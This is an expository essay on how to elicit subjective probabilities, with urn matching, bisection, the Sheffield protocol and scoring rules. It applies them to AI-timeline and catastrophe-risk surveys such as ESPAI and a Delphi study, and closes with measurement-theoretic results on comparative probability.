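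Gajdos, Massoni and Vergnaud report the most favourable result for matching in *Confidence Measurement in the Light of Signal Detection Theory*. They showed students in Paris two circles of dots for about a second, then asked which circle had more dots and how confident the students were. Each student did this 100 times, with feedback after every trial, and between 35 and 40 students used each method. The researchers used each student's success rate to calculate how confident an ideal observer with equally good perception would have been. They then measured how far the student's reported confidence was from this ideal.

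| Method | Average distance from ideal | Most visible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Paid matching | 0.52 | None as large as the other two |
| Unpaid rating | 0.81 | Many answers left at 75%, where the slider started |
| Quadratic scoring | 0.86 | 40% of answers at full confidence, against an ideal of 18% |

The slider for paid matching also started at 75%, but those students moved it, apparently because they were paid. Students were still overconfident with all three methods, and when they reported certainty they were right only about 84% of the time.

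Matching had a smaller advantage, or none, in other experiments. *In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) reports an experiment that asked people about their performance on a cognitive task and a perceptual one. Paid matching was the best method for telling right answers from wrong ones, but quadratic scoring reduced overconfidence, and unpaid reports were accurate too. Hollard and his colleagues still preferred matching overall. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compares unpaid reports with five paid methods in a two-player game. The unpaid reports were just as accurate, and their probabilities for complementary events came just as close to summing to 100%. The paid answers were better only at predicting what the participants themselves would do in the game.

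Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening that suggests why the results differ. Participants had to judge which of two buckets an experimenter was drawing balls from. Overall, paid matching and unpaid reports were about equally accurate. Matching helped participants who were good at reasoning about probability when they had to revise their beliefs after a draw. Unpaid reports did better, especially among the weaker reasoners, when the draw carried no information and participants only had to repeat a probability they already knew, which suggests that a complicated payment rule can confuse people about an easy question.

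How the choices are presented also affects the answers. In an experiment by Holt and Smith, also in the review, a list of choices produced the smallest average errors, and a table of quadratic scores without probability labels produced the largest. Healy reports that in his work with Alexander Brown, participants didn't answer truthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen, but did when each choice appeared separately and in random order. He still recommends the list for most experiments because separate questions take too long.

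Charness and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that complex paid methods systematically beat simply asking. This makes the lack of payment less worrying for questions about catastrophe. But the unpaid participants in these experiments reported a number directly, as ESPAI's respondents did, so the experiments don't show whether an unpaid comparison with an urn would have done better. The tasks also involved dots, games and buckets, where the answer is soon known and the probabilities are mostly far from zero. Doing well on them is weak evidence that someone can distinguish a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% risk.

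### From red balls to a credence

A match at 3 red balls in 100 shows a credence of 3% only if the person thinks every ball is equally likely to be drawn. Each ball then has a credence of 0.01, and the 3 red balls together have 0.03. Someone who suspects that the questioner has hidden the red balls at the bottom will ask for more of them before calling the events equally likely, so their match will be higher than their credence. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu guarded against this sort of suspicion by filling the bag before the students chose their numbers.

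With a wheel or a random number generator, there may be nothing to count, so the person's credence has to match the chance they know the device has. Philosophers call this rule the Principal Principle. People can accept the rule and still have a poor feel for small chances. If a 3% chance feels more like 6% to someone, they will match it to a catastrophe they consider 6% likely.

The device must also be independent of the AI event. The prize formula holds only if the chance of a red ball is m with or without a catastrophe. If red were more likely in the worlds where the prize is worthless, the ticket on red would be worth less and the match would change. Even without a prize, a catastrophe must not be able to stop the draw. Suppose the event is extinction by 2100 and the draw is due in 2101. A red ball then requires humanity to survive, so its probability is m(1 − p) instead of m. The two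 events are equally likely when m = p / (1 − p), so someone with a credence of 20% will give a match of 25%. The questioner can avoid this by having someone draw the ball today and leave it, unseen, in a sealed box.

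## Dividing the possibilities into equally likely parts

In *bisection*, a person splits the range of possible outcomes at the point where both parts seem equally likely. If exactly one of the two parts must come true, each has a credence of one half. The person expresses a probability without having to name one and, unlike in matching a risk to an urn, doesn't need a device with known chances.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a researcher considers when AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A questioner asks whether this is more likely to happen before 2060 or not, where "not" includes never happening, so that the two parts cover every possibility. The researcher thinks "before 2060" is more likely, so the questioner tries 2040, and now "not before 2040" seems more likely. They keep adjusting the year until they reach 2047, where the two parts seem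 equally likely. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, suggests asking instead for the value at which the expert would be equally surprised to see the result fall above or below it.

The researcher's halfway point, or median, is 2047. Splitting each half in the same way gives the *quartiles*. The researcher divides the futures in which the milestone arrives before 2047 at 2037, and the rest at 2067. This gives four periods with a credence of 25% each: before 2037, from 2037 to 2046, from 2047 to 2066, and 2067 or later (including never). To check the splits, the questioner can ask whether arrival between 2037 and 2066 seems as likely as all the other possibilities combined.

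This method doesn't work directly for an event that the person thinks will probably never happen. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance will think, whatever date they consider, that it is more likely to happen later or never than to happen by then. They can instead suppose that a catastrophe does happen and divide its possible dates into two equally likely periods. If the dividing date is 2060, their probability of a catastrophe before 2060 is half of 5%, or 2.5%, but the 5% has to come from some other method.

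### The Sheffield protocol

Statisticians use bisection to obtain a whole probability distribution from a group of experts. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes one established procedure, the Sheffield protocol. A facilitator first asks each expert to write down privately the lowest and highest values they find plausible. The expert then imagines being told that the true value lies just outside this range, and widens the range unless they would think the claim must be wrong. After that, they give a median and quartiles.

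This order is meant to limit *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes up first. O'Hagan asked people on his courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About 90 people gave the probability that it was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million, and about 90 others answered in the opposite order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities to both. In the Sheffield protocol, the experts supply all the numbers themselves, and the two ends of the plausible range should pull their estimates of the median in opposite directions.

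O'Hagan also avoids asking for a range that the expert is 95% sure of. He asked another class for an upper limit on how long a taxi journey would take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked them to be "95% confident" or "almost sure". They seem to have treated 95% as a loose phrase, and a request for an equal split is more definite.

Software then fits a curve to each expert's median and quartiles. The experts compare their curves, argue about the differences, and try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. O'Hagan led such a workshop in 2014, in which five experts estimated how many long-term health conditions people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. Their curves differed widely before the discussion. He doesn't claim that the protocol is more accurate than other protocols. Testing that would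 require assigning many real experts to protocols at random and asking them questions with known answers.

In another version of the protocol, experts divide the range into thirds. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites studies that found more overconfidence with bisection than with thirds. It also cites a comparison of four temperature forecasters, in which the two who used bisection came much closer to the observed frequencies than the two who gave probabilities for fixed intervals, though this is a very small sample.

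Fitting a curve adds information the expert never gave. The imaginary researcher's quartiles are 10, 20 and 40 years away, and two common curves pass through all three. One is the lognormal, in which the chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/20)/1.03), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other is the log-logistic, in which the chance is 1/(1 + (20/t)^1.58).

| Milestone arrives within | Lognormal curve | Log-logistic curve |
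|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 9% | 10% |
| 2 years | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The curves hardly differ at five years, but at one year the log-logistic gives nearly five times the probability of the lognormal. Nothing the researcher has said favours either curve, so small probabilities read off a fitted curve depend heavily on which curve is chosen. Both curves also eventually climb to 100%, which removes any credence that the milestone will never arrive.

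### Equal parts from choices between bets

Economists have a version of bisection that uses choices instead of stated judgements. They call two events *exchangeable* for a person who doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them, and treat such events as equally likely. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) used this method with 62 students. The students considered three quantities, each about three months in the future: the change in the French stock index on 31 May 2006, the temperature in Paris that day, and the temperature in a remote country.

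As in the Rotterdam temperature experiment, the students chose between bets on either side of a dividing value until they were indifferent. The bets here were for €1,000. The researchers then split each half, and split the outermost quarters again to find the lowest and highest eighths.

After finding the quartiles, they also checked for consistency by looking for the value that divided the middle two quarters equally, which should have been the original median. The two values correlated above 0.9 in all but one comparison. Their averages differed significantly in only one of six cases, the remote country's temperature when the choices were hypothetical. The students' median curves for Paris were close to the temperature record since 1900. The students expected large moves in the stock index, especially gains, more often than such moves occurred that year.

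The students' attitudes to unknown odds should cancel out here too. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) extends the idea from Ramsey's even chance to any number of parts. If n events cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and a person is indifferent about which of them carries a prize, then under fairly general assumptions about choice each has a probability of 1/n for that person, even if they dislike risk. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, Baillon (2008) found in experiments that the method avoids distortions from people's preference for betting on some kinds of uncertainty over others. But his results also raised doubts about whether the probabilities of the parts add up as they should, and two equally likely halves each have a probability of one half only if their probabilities sum to one.

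People may also have a reason to lie. The questions are *chained*, meaning each answer determines the next bets on offer, so a participant could give a false answer to get better bets later. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw (2012), in *Do monetary incentives and chained questions affect the validity of risk estimates*, tested this with 80 people recruited outside supermarkets in Trento, Italy. The participants split the possible values of three quantities in 2030, such as the number of apples in a sample of 100 that would contain pesticide residues. Half of the experimental conditions used real money. The researchers either asked about one quantity at a time, which made the chain easy to see, or mixed questions about the three quantities to hide it.

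They counted a split as valid if the participant would give up a bet on either part for the same sure sum.

| | Chain hidden | Chain visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 39% valid | 26% valid |
| Hypothetical money | 30% valid | 22% valid |

Real money seems to have helped, but showing the chain cancelled the benefit. Each group had only 16 to 23 members, so the percentages are rough. Some failures may have come from careless answers about the sure sums rather than from bad splits. Even so, most splits failed in every group.

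The researchers couldn't wait until 2030 to pay the winner, so they promised to pay if the chosen range contained the value that scientists were predicting at the time of the study. This gave participants a reason to guess the scientists' forecast instead of reporting their own beliefs. Bets on an AI milestone don't need such a substitute if everyone is willing to wait. Bets that it will arrive before 2047 and bets that it won't can be paid on the same day, because by 2047 everyone will know whether it has. For a catastrophe, the questioner should leave out the prize, as with the urn.

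### How errors build up

Repeated bisection can produce an unlikely event to compare with an unlikely catastrophe. A person can divide the possible arrival dates of a milestone into two equally likely periods, then keep dividing the earliest period in the same way. Each division halves the credence in the earliest period, so after six it is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The questioner can then ask whether an AI catastrophe by 2100 seems more or less likely than the milestone arriving in that period. The same method works with next spring's temperature in Paris, which the person may find easier to think about.

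Any error in a split carries over into all the later ones. If the part the person keeps has a share s of the credence each time, six splits leave s^6 of the original credence. The table shows what happens when a person believes they are splitting evenly but always keeps 45% or always keeps 55%.

| Splits | Intended credence | Always keeping 45% | Always keeping 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
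| 2 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9.1% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

A 45:55 split is a small mistake that probably few people would notice. After six such splits, the result can be as low as 0.8% or as high as 2.8%, more than three times as much. If each error were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the result would fall between 1.2% and 1.9% about 78% of the time. But a person who consistently places the dividing date too early or too late will make the same mistake at every step.

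An urn search doesn't accumulate errors in this way, because every comparison is with a known chance. A bad answer at 25 balls doesn't change the chance of drawing one of 3 balls. Splitting into thirds also helps a little, since four steps reach 1/81, or about 1.2%. The problem is minor for probabilities near the middle of the scale, where one or two splits are enough.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

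A survey team can ask directly for a few points on the curve instead of searching for equal parts. It can name a probability and ask for the year by which the milestone is that likely to have arrived, or name a year and ask for the probability that it will have arrived by then. A coherent respondent's answers to both kinds of question should lie on the same curve.

Grace and colleagues tested this in the 2023 ESPAI by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two question formats. Those in the fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Those in the fixed-years group usually gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's name for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its 50% point was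 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group.

The earlier surveys also produced later dates with fixed years, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke. Anchoring may partly explain it, since the fixed-years format shows everyone a 50-year horizon. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. They fitted a gamma curve, a flexible curve with two parameters, to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves, giving the two formats equal weight. This produced the published forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. The fixed-probabilities answers alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the fixed-years answers about 2057.

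Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. The probability that the final curve gives for a particular year therefore depends on those calls as well as on the respondents' answers. The next table shows the size of the effect using the simplest gamma curve, the exponential, with each group's median. This is only a rough illustration, because the survey's averaged curves have a different shape.

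| Milestone feasible within | Median of 17 years | Median of 34 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 10% |
| 10 years | 33% | 18% |
| 20 years | 56% | 33% |
| 50 years | 87% | 64% |

The choice of format also affects the estimate of any risk that depends on the milestone. Suppose someone thinks that high-level machine intelligence would bring a 10% chance of immediate catastrophe. Their estimated risk within 20 years is 5.6% on one curve and 3.3% on the other. The gap narrows at long horizons because both curves approach certainty, so the format affects a risk "by 2100" less than a risk "by 2030".

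Wording had an even larger effect than format. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, which sounds almost the same as when machines could do every task. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents asked about all occupations had first considered several particular ones. Even so, it is hard to believe that people with a settled curve in mind would give answers so far apart.

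### Which format identifies good forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the same two formats on questions that resolve quickly. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and gave them forecasting questions in five surveys. One question asked for the dollar's value in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, participants divided 100% among ranges such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85". In the quantile format, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below.

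The quantile format was much better than the probability format at showing who was good at forecasting. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, and 17% for probabilities. Even with only six questions in a set, people who did well on one quantile question tended to do well on the others, which was much less true of the probability questions.

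Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a different accuracy score for each format. Their simulations showed that probability scores bunch together when a question turns out as expected, which makes skill harder to see. Some people also misunderstood the quantile questions and gave values out of order, such as a 75% value below their 50% value.

The fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI used the quantile format, so the study gives some reason to prefer that half's answers when the aim is to find skilled respondents. But the study measured how consistent people's scores were, and a format could produce consistent scores while making everyone's dates too early. The study therefore can't show whether 17 years or 34 is closer to the truth.

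### Spreading probability over levels of harm

The probability format is also common in questions about how bad AI's effects will be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used this format. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

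Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisational-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments did nothing new about AI. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. That figure fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

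These numbers are far higher than the LEAP panel's median of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, which was for the death of a tenth of humanity. An expert in the Delphi study could answer 20% because they expected large financial losses, even if they expected very few deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally serious.

The boundaries between levels also affected the answers. The researchers had planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

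Even with perfect boundaries, the number of levels can influence the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories of causes, and another saw three of the same categories plus "all other problems". The second group gave higher probabilities to the three shared categories, apparently because it gave too little to the causes its list didn't name. O'Hagan found a similar pattern when he asked a class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. The average probability of fewer than 60 was 7.7% when that was a single category, and 10.4% when he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50". His sample was small, and he treats the result as suggestive.

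For this reason, O'Hagan prefers quartiles or thirds to another option in the Sheffield protocol, in which experts place counters in about ten bins. The Delphi study's 100 points work much like the counters. An even spread of points over its five levels would put 20% on catastrophe. Suppose an expert believes the probability of catastrophe is 2%, but their answer moves a fifth of the way towards an even spread. They will report 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If the researchers had split the catastrophic level in two, an even spread would put a third of the points on those two levels, and the same expert would report about 8.3% for the two combined.

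Nobody knows how strongly this tendency affected the 272 experts, who had three rounds to reconsider. Saeri and colleagues could have measured it by giving random groups differently divided scales, as Grace and colleagues did with years and probabilities, but they used one scale for everyone.

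## How comparisons become numbers

Matching a risk to an urn and bisecting a range of dates both turn comparative judgements into a number. This is justified only if the person's judgements are consistent with each other. Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent quantities such as length, weight or confidence. It gives exact conditions under which some set of probabilities fits a person's comparisons, and stricter conditions under which only one set does.

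### De Finetti's axioms

The theory's basic judgement is that a person is at least as confident in A as in B, which theorists write as A ≽ B. If B ≽ A also holds, the person is equally confident in both; otherwise, they are more confident in A. A person's *ranking* is their complete set of such judgements about a group of events, including every event that can be formed from the others using "and", "or" and "not".

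Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* sets out the five axioms de Finetti proposed for rankings. The table puts them in plain words and adds an example of each.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | A certain event is more likely than an impossible one | "It will rain or it won't" is more likely than "it will rain and it won't" |
| Non-negativity | Every event is at least as likely as an impossible one | Snow in Cairo tomorrow is at least as likely as a four-sided triangle |
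| Transitivity | If A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as C | Someone who ranks rain above hail, and hail above snow, ranks rain above snow |
| Totality | Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other | Someone asked about a war and a pandemic ranks one higher or calls them equally likely |
| Quasi-additivity | Adding the same event to both sides doesn't change their order, if it overlaps with neither | If a milestone is more likely in the 2030s than the 2040s, "2030s or 2050s" is more likely than "2040s or 2050s" |

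Real people often break totality, because they have no view on some pairs, and they sometimes break transitivity, but the classic theorems assume both.

Quasi-additivity reflects how probabilities add. The probability of "A or Z" is p(A) + p(Z) when A and Z can't both happen, so adding Z to both sides of a comparison adds the same number to both without changing which is larger. The axiom also leads to the rule that a narrow event can't rank above a broader one that contains it, which the ESPAI medians broke. For example, a catastrophe without AI is at least as likely as an impossible event. Adding "an AI catastrophe" to both sides shows that a catastrophe of any kind is at least as likely as an AI catastrophe.

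### A ranking that no probabilities fit

De Finetti conjectured that every ranking that obeys his axioms has probabilities to match. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted him in 1959 with a ranking of the events that can be built from five outcomes, a, b, c, d and e. It includes these four judgements:

| Less likely | More likely | What the probabilities would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | p(d) < p(a) + p(c) |
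| b or c | a or d | p(b) + p(c) < p(a) + p(d) |
| a or e | c or d | p(a) + p(e) < p(c) + p(d) |
| a or c or d | b or e | p(a) + p(c) + p(d) < p(b) + p(e) |

Adding the four inequalities gives 2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e) on both sides. This sum can't be less than itself, so no probabilities satisfy all four inequalities.

Such a ranking can obey all five axioms, and one is easy to build starting from an urn of 100 balls, with 7 marked a, 11 marked b, 20 marked c, 25 marked d and 37 marked e. Someone who ranks all 32 possible events by their number of balls obeys the axioms and agrees with the first three judgements in the table (25 balls against 27, 31 against 32, and 44 against 45). They disagree with the last, because "a or c or d" has 52 balls and "b or e" has 48.

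Suppose they reverse that one judgement and keep all the others. The ranking is still transitive, because no other event has between 48 and 52 balls. It also still satisfies quasi-additivity, because the two events share no outcomes and together cover every possibility, so no outcome can be added to both or removed from both. The new ranking therefore obeys every axiom, but no probabilities fit it.

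A person with this ranking could lose money whatever happened. Since they think "a or c" is more likely than d, they would pay a little to exchange a ticket that pays £1 if d occurs for one that pays £1 if a or c occurs. They would pay for the other three exchanges in the table for the same reason. But the four new tickets always pay the same total as the four original ones (£2 if a, c or d occurs, and £1 if b or e occurs), so the person loses whatever they paid for the exchanges.

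### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott replaced transitivity and quasi-additivity with one stronger condition. It applies to two lists with the same number of events, such as the two columns of tickets above. The lists balance if, whatever happens, the same number of events on each list will come true. If the lists balance and a person thinks each event on one list is at least as likely as its partner on the other, Scott's condition requires the person to consider the events in every pair equally likely.

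Scott's theorem states that at least one set of probabilities exactly fits a ranking of finitely many events if and only if the ranking satisfies non-triviality, non-negativity, totality and this condition.

Half of the proof follows from the fact that the expected number of true events on a list is the sum of the probabilities of the events on it. Balanced lists therefore have equal sums, so if one list has the more probable event in some pairs, it must have the less probable event in others.

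The other half is geometric, and Konek explains it in terms of gambles. Someone who thinks A is at least as likely as B should accept a gamble that pays £1 if A happens and costs £1 if B happens, along with any combination of such gambles. If they think A is less likely than B, they should refuse the gamble and any mixture of such gambles. Each gamble is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs under each outcome. Scott's condition ensures that the acceptable and unacceptable gambles form two regions that don't overlap, so a flat surface can separate them. The tilt of that surface gives the probability of each outcome.

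Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, shows that the new condition includes transitivity. The lists A, B, C and B, C, A balance because they contain the same events, so if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then C can't be more likely than A.

Suppes also points out that Scott's condition is harder to check in practice than transitivity, because it applies to lists of any length, while transitivity involves only three events at a time. The number of events also doubles with each added outcome. Five outcomes produce 32 events and 496 pairs to compare, ten produce 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs, and 30 produce more than a billion events. A survey can reveal incoherent answers, but it can't include enough questions to show that a respondent's whole ranking is coherent.

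### Many probabilities for one ranking

Scott's theorem guarantees at least one set of probabilities that fits the ranking, and usually there are many. Elliott gives an example with three outcomes, where one is more likely than the other two combined and those two are not equally likely. The probability of the most likely outcome could be anything between 1/2 and 1, such as 2/3 or 3/4, without changing the ranking.

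Suppose a researcher thinks that a catastrophe by 2100 is less likely than no catastrophe, and that a catastrophe caused by AI is less likely than one without AI. All three columns of the table fit this ranking.

| | Very worried | Fairly worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 66.7% | 75% | 97% |
| Catastrophe without AI | 22.2% | 15% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | 11.1% | 10% | 1% |

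The ranking limits the probability of an AI catastrophe to between 0% and 25%. All the median estimates from LEAP's experts, which run from 0.08% to 10%, lie in that range. Ranking a few broad outcomes therefore does almost nothing to narrow down the size of the risk.

One judgement of equal confidence may not be enough to determine every probability. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a manuscript on how probabilities get their meaning, gives an example with three outcomes, one of which is exactly as likely as the other two together. Its probability must be 1/2, but the manuscript shows that the other two could have probabilities of 2/6 and 1/6, 3/8 and 1/8, or 4/10 and 1/10. Although the ranking is the same in each case, the more likely of these two outcomes could be two, three or four times as likely as the other.

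Other kinds of judgement can sometimes narrow the range. In the manuscript's example, a person could also compare conditional claims, such as "A if B happens" with "C if D happens". These comparisons distinguish the pair 2/6 and 1/6 from the other two pairs, but they can't distinguish 3/8 and 1/8 from 4/10 and 1/10.

Judgements about independence can help too. Elliott describes four outcomes, here called w, x, y and z, whose probabilities could be 2%, 8%, 18% and 72% or 3%, 8%, 18% and 71% without changing the ranking. The events "x or z" and "y or z" both happen only if z does, so they are independent if multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of z. They are independent under the first set, because 80% × 90% = 72%, but not under the second, because 79% × 89% is about 70.3% rather than 71%. Someone who considers the events independent can therefore rule out the second set.

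### How equal confidence fixes the scale

The simplest way to get a single number is the one that bisection uses, dividing all the possibilities into equally likely parts.

Elliott discusses two conditions that guarantee a unique set of probabilities for a ranking that already satisfies Scott's theorem. *Solvability* requires that whenever A is at least as likely as B, there is some event C such that "B or C" is exactly as likely as A. This is very restrictive because it forces all outcomes to be equally likely, except any that the person rules out entirely. Drawing a ball from an ordinary urn meets this condition because each ball is equally likely to be drawn.

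*Scalability* is less strict. It requires that repeated division into equally likely parts can reach every outcome from the whole. In Elliott's example, one outcome is as likely as the other three together, the next is as likely as the remaining two together, and those two are equally likely. Their probabilities must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A researcher gets the same pattern by splitting the possible dates of an AI milestone into two equally likely periods, then splitting the earliest period in the same way twice more.

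Even scalability is a stronger condition than necessary. The manuscript gives a ranking of four outcomes in which three are equally likely and the fourth is as likely as any two of them together. No division of the whole into equal parts will measure the most likely outcome, but it must count for two units out of five, so its probability is 2/5. *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) develops three sets of conditions for cases that an earlier test by the psychologist Duncan Luce did not cover.

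Suppes and Mario Zanotti looked for an exact test in 1976. They imagined a person ranking bundles that contain several copies of an event. In the example above, five copies of the largest outcome would rank equal to two copies of a certainty, which again gives 2/5. They claimed that a ranking has a unique set of probabilities if it can be extended to all such bundles in a well-behaved way. The manuscript corrects this claim by adding that the extension must also be unique. If a ranking only places one of two outcomes as more likely than the other, many extensions are possible, and each gives different probabilities.

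Elliott doubts that people can make sense of these bundles. Five copies of "heads" could mean five tosses of a coin, but it is much less clear what five copies of a one-off event would mean. This is a serious difficulty when eliciting the probability of human extinction, which can happen only once.

### Adding a fair coin

In 1954, Savage instead required that the possibilities can be divided as finely as necessary. If A is less likely than B, there must be a way to divide all the possibilities into parts so small that adding any one of them to A still leaves A less likely than B. A short list of outcomes can't satisfy this, but Savage argued that anyone can satisfy it by imagining a coin that they believe is fair however many times it is tossed.

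A coin would quickly narrow the worried researcher's range of 0% to 25%. Suppose they think an AI catastrophe is less likely than five heads in a row (3.1%) but more likely than six (1.6%). Ten tosses allow much finer comparisons because they have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the catastrophe seems more likely than getting one of 20 chosen sequences, but less likely than getting one of 21, the researcher's credence is between 1.95% and 2.05%. Each additional toss halves the gap. As with an urn, the precision comes from the researcher being equally confident in each of the device's possible outcomes.

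Suppes objects that Savage's requirement has nothing to do with being rational. He argues that a true axiom of rationality should still hold after some possibilities are removed. Transitivity passes this test, but Savage's requirement fails because taking away the coin breaks it without making anyone less rational. Suppes also finds it "psychologically very unrealistic" that thinking about coin tosses would help a patient decide whether to have major surgery.

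This objection is convincing against the claim that every rational person must have exact credences, but weaker against using a coin or an urn in elicitation, because the questioner can supply the device and many people can answer the questions. Still, someone who has never compared an AI catastrophe with 20 sequences of coin tosses may be forming that judgement for the first time when asked, so some of the precision in their answer may come from the procedure rather than from a belief they already had.

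### Whether comparisons are all there is

Philosophers disagree about what these theorems show. *Comparativists* hold that comparisons are more basic than numerical credences. Stefánsson (2016) defends a strong version, in which comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief are not. On his view, the rules of probability are rules about which comparisons a person may combine.

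Konek describes three ways to develop the idea, which he calls measurement-theoretic, decision-theoretic and epistemic interpretivist. The third is his own proposal. He also notes a disagreement about what a comparative belief is. De Finetti and Savage hold that being more confident in A than in B is roughly the same as preferring a bet on A to the same bet on B. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce treat it as a judgement in its own right, which helps to explain such preferences. Konek imagines two people in a state of nirvana who don't care about any outcome. They have no preferences between bets but could still disagree about which events are more likely.

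Bets on extinction put everyone in much the same position, so the comparisons used in elicitation make sense only if Jeffrey and Joyce are right that such comparisons are judgements.

Comparativists also need to explain what it means to be twice as confident in one thing as in another, since a ranking contains only "more", "less" and "equal". They usually do this by analogy with length. One plank is twice as long as another if it is as long as two copies of the shorter plank laid end to end. Similarly, a person is twice as confident in A as in B if they consider A as likely as "C or D", where they think C and D can't both happen and each is as likely as B. By this definition, a researcher who matches one risk to 6 red balls and another to 3 is twice as confident in the first as in the second.

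Elliott's main objection is that people can be twice as confident in one thing as in another even when there are no such copies. Suppose two people consider only whether it will rain or stay dry, and both rank dry weather as more likely. Each can choose a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry or one that pays $2 if it rains. Someone who gives dry weather a 60% chance expects 60 cents from the first ticket and 80 cents from the second, so they should choose the second. Someone who gives it a 75% chance expects 75 cents and 50 cents, so they should choose the first. In general, a person should choose the dry-weather ticket only if they are more than twice as confident in dry weather as in rain. Their choice therefore depends on how much more confident they are, which a ranking doesn't show.

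A comparativist can reply that the ranking is too small, and that the two people's rankings would differ if they also compared the weather with a coin or an urn. According to the manuscript, the comparativist has to show that people actually have this richer ranking, not just that they could, and that it always contains enough structure to fix the ratios. The manuscript's own view is that ratios of confidence get their meaning from choices, much as ratios of density depend on mass and volume. Joining two identical blocks of iron doubles the mass but leaves the density unchanged, yet it still makes sense to say that iron is about three times as dense as aluminium.

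The comparativist's reply works well for a researcher who has just completed an urn search, because they have made the extra comparisons. It is less convincing for an ESPAI respondent who only typed a percentage.

Incoherent rankings are another problem for comparativists. Elliott thinks it obvious that people who make logical mistakes can still believe one thing much more than another. But the comparison with length relies on quasi-additivity, which such mistakes can break. He partly extends the theory to these people by changing which events count as incompatible, but the extended theory still requires them to be most confident in a certainty and still rules out many of the mistakes it was meant to allow.

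### Comparing one person's confidence with another's

A ranking covers only one person's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether Ann is more confident than Bob that AI will cause a catastrophe. *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence* (Elliott, 2022) examines Stefánsson's solution, which assumes that "any two rational people believe equally strongly whatever they fully believe", and likewise for whatever they believe least. If Ann's and Bob's scales have the same top and bottom, and only one set of probabilities fits each person's ranking, their credences in between can be compared.

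Elliott replies with a parody. Suppose someone assumed that the mass of the whole universe equals its volume, and that zero mass equals zero volume. They could then "compare" the mass of a brick with the volume of a balloon by calculating each as a fraction of the universe's total. The calculation would be well defined but meaningless, because nothing justifies treating the ends of the two scales as equal.

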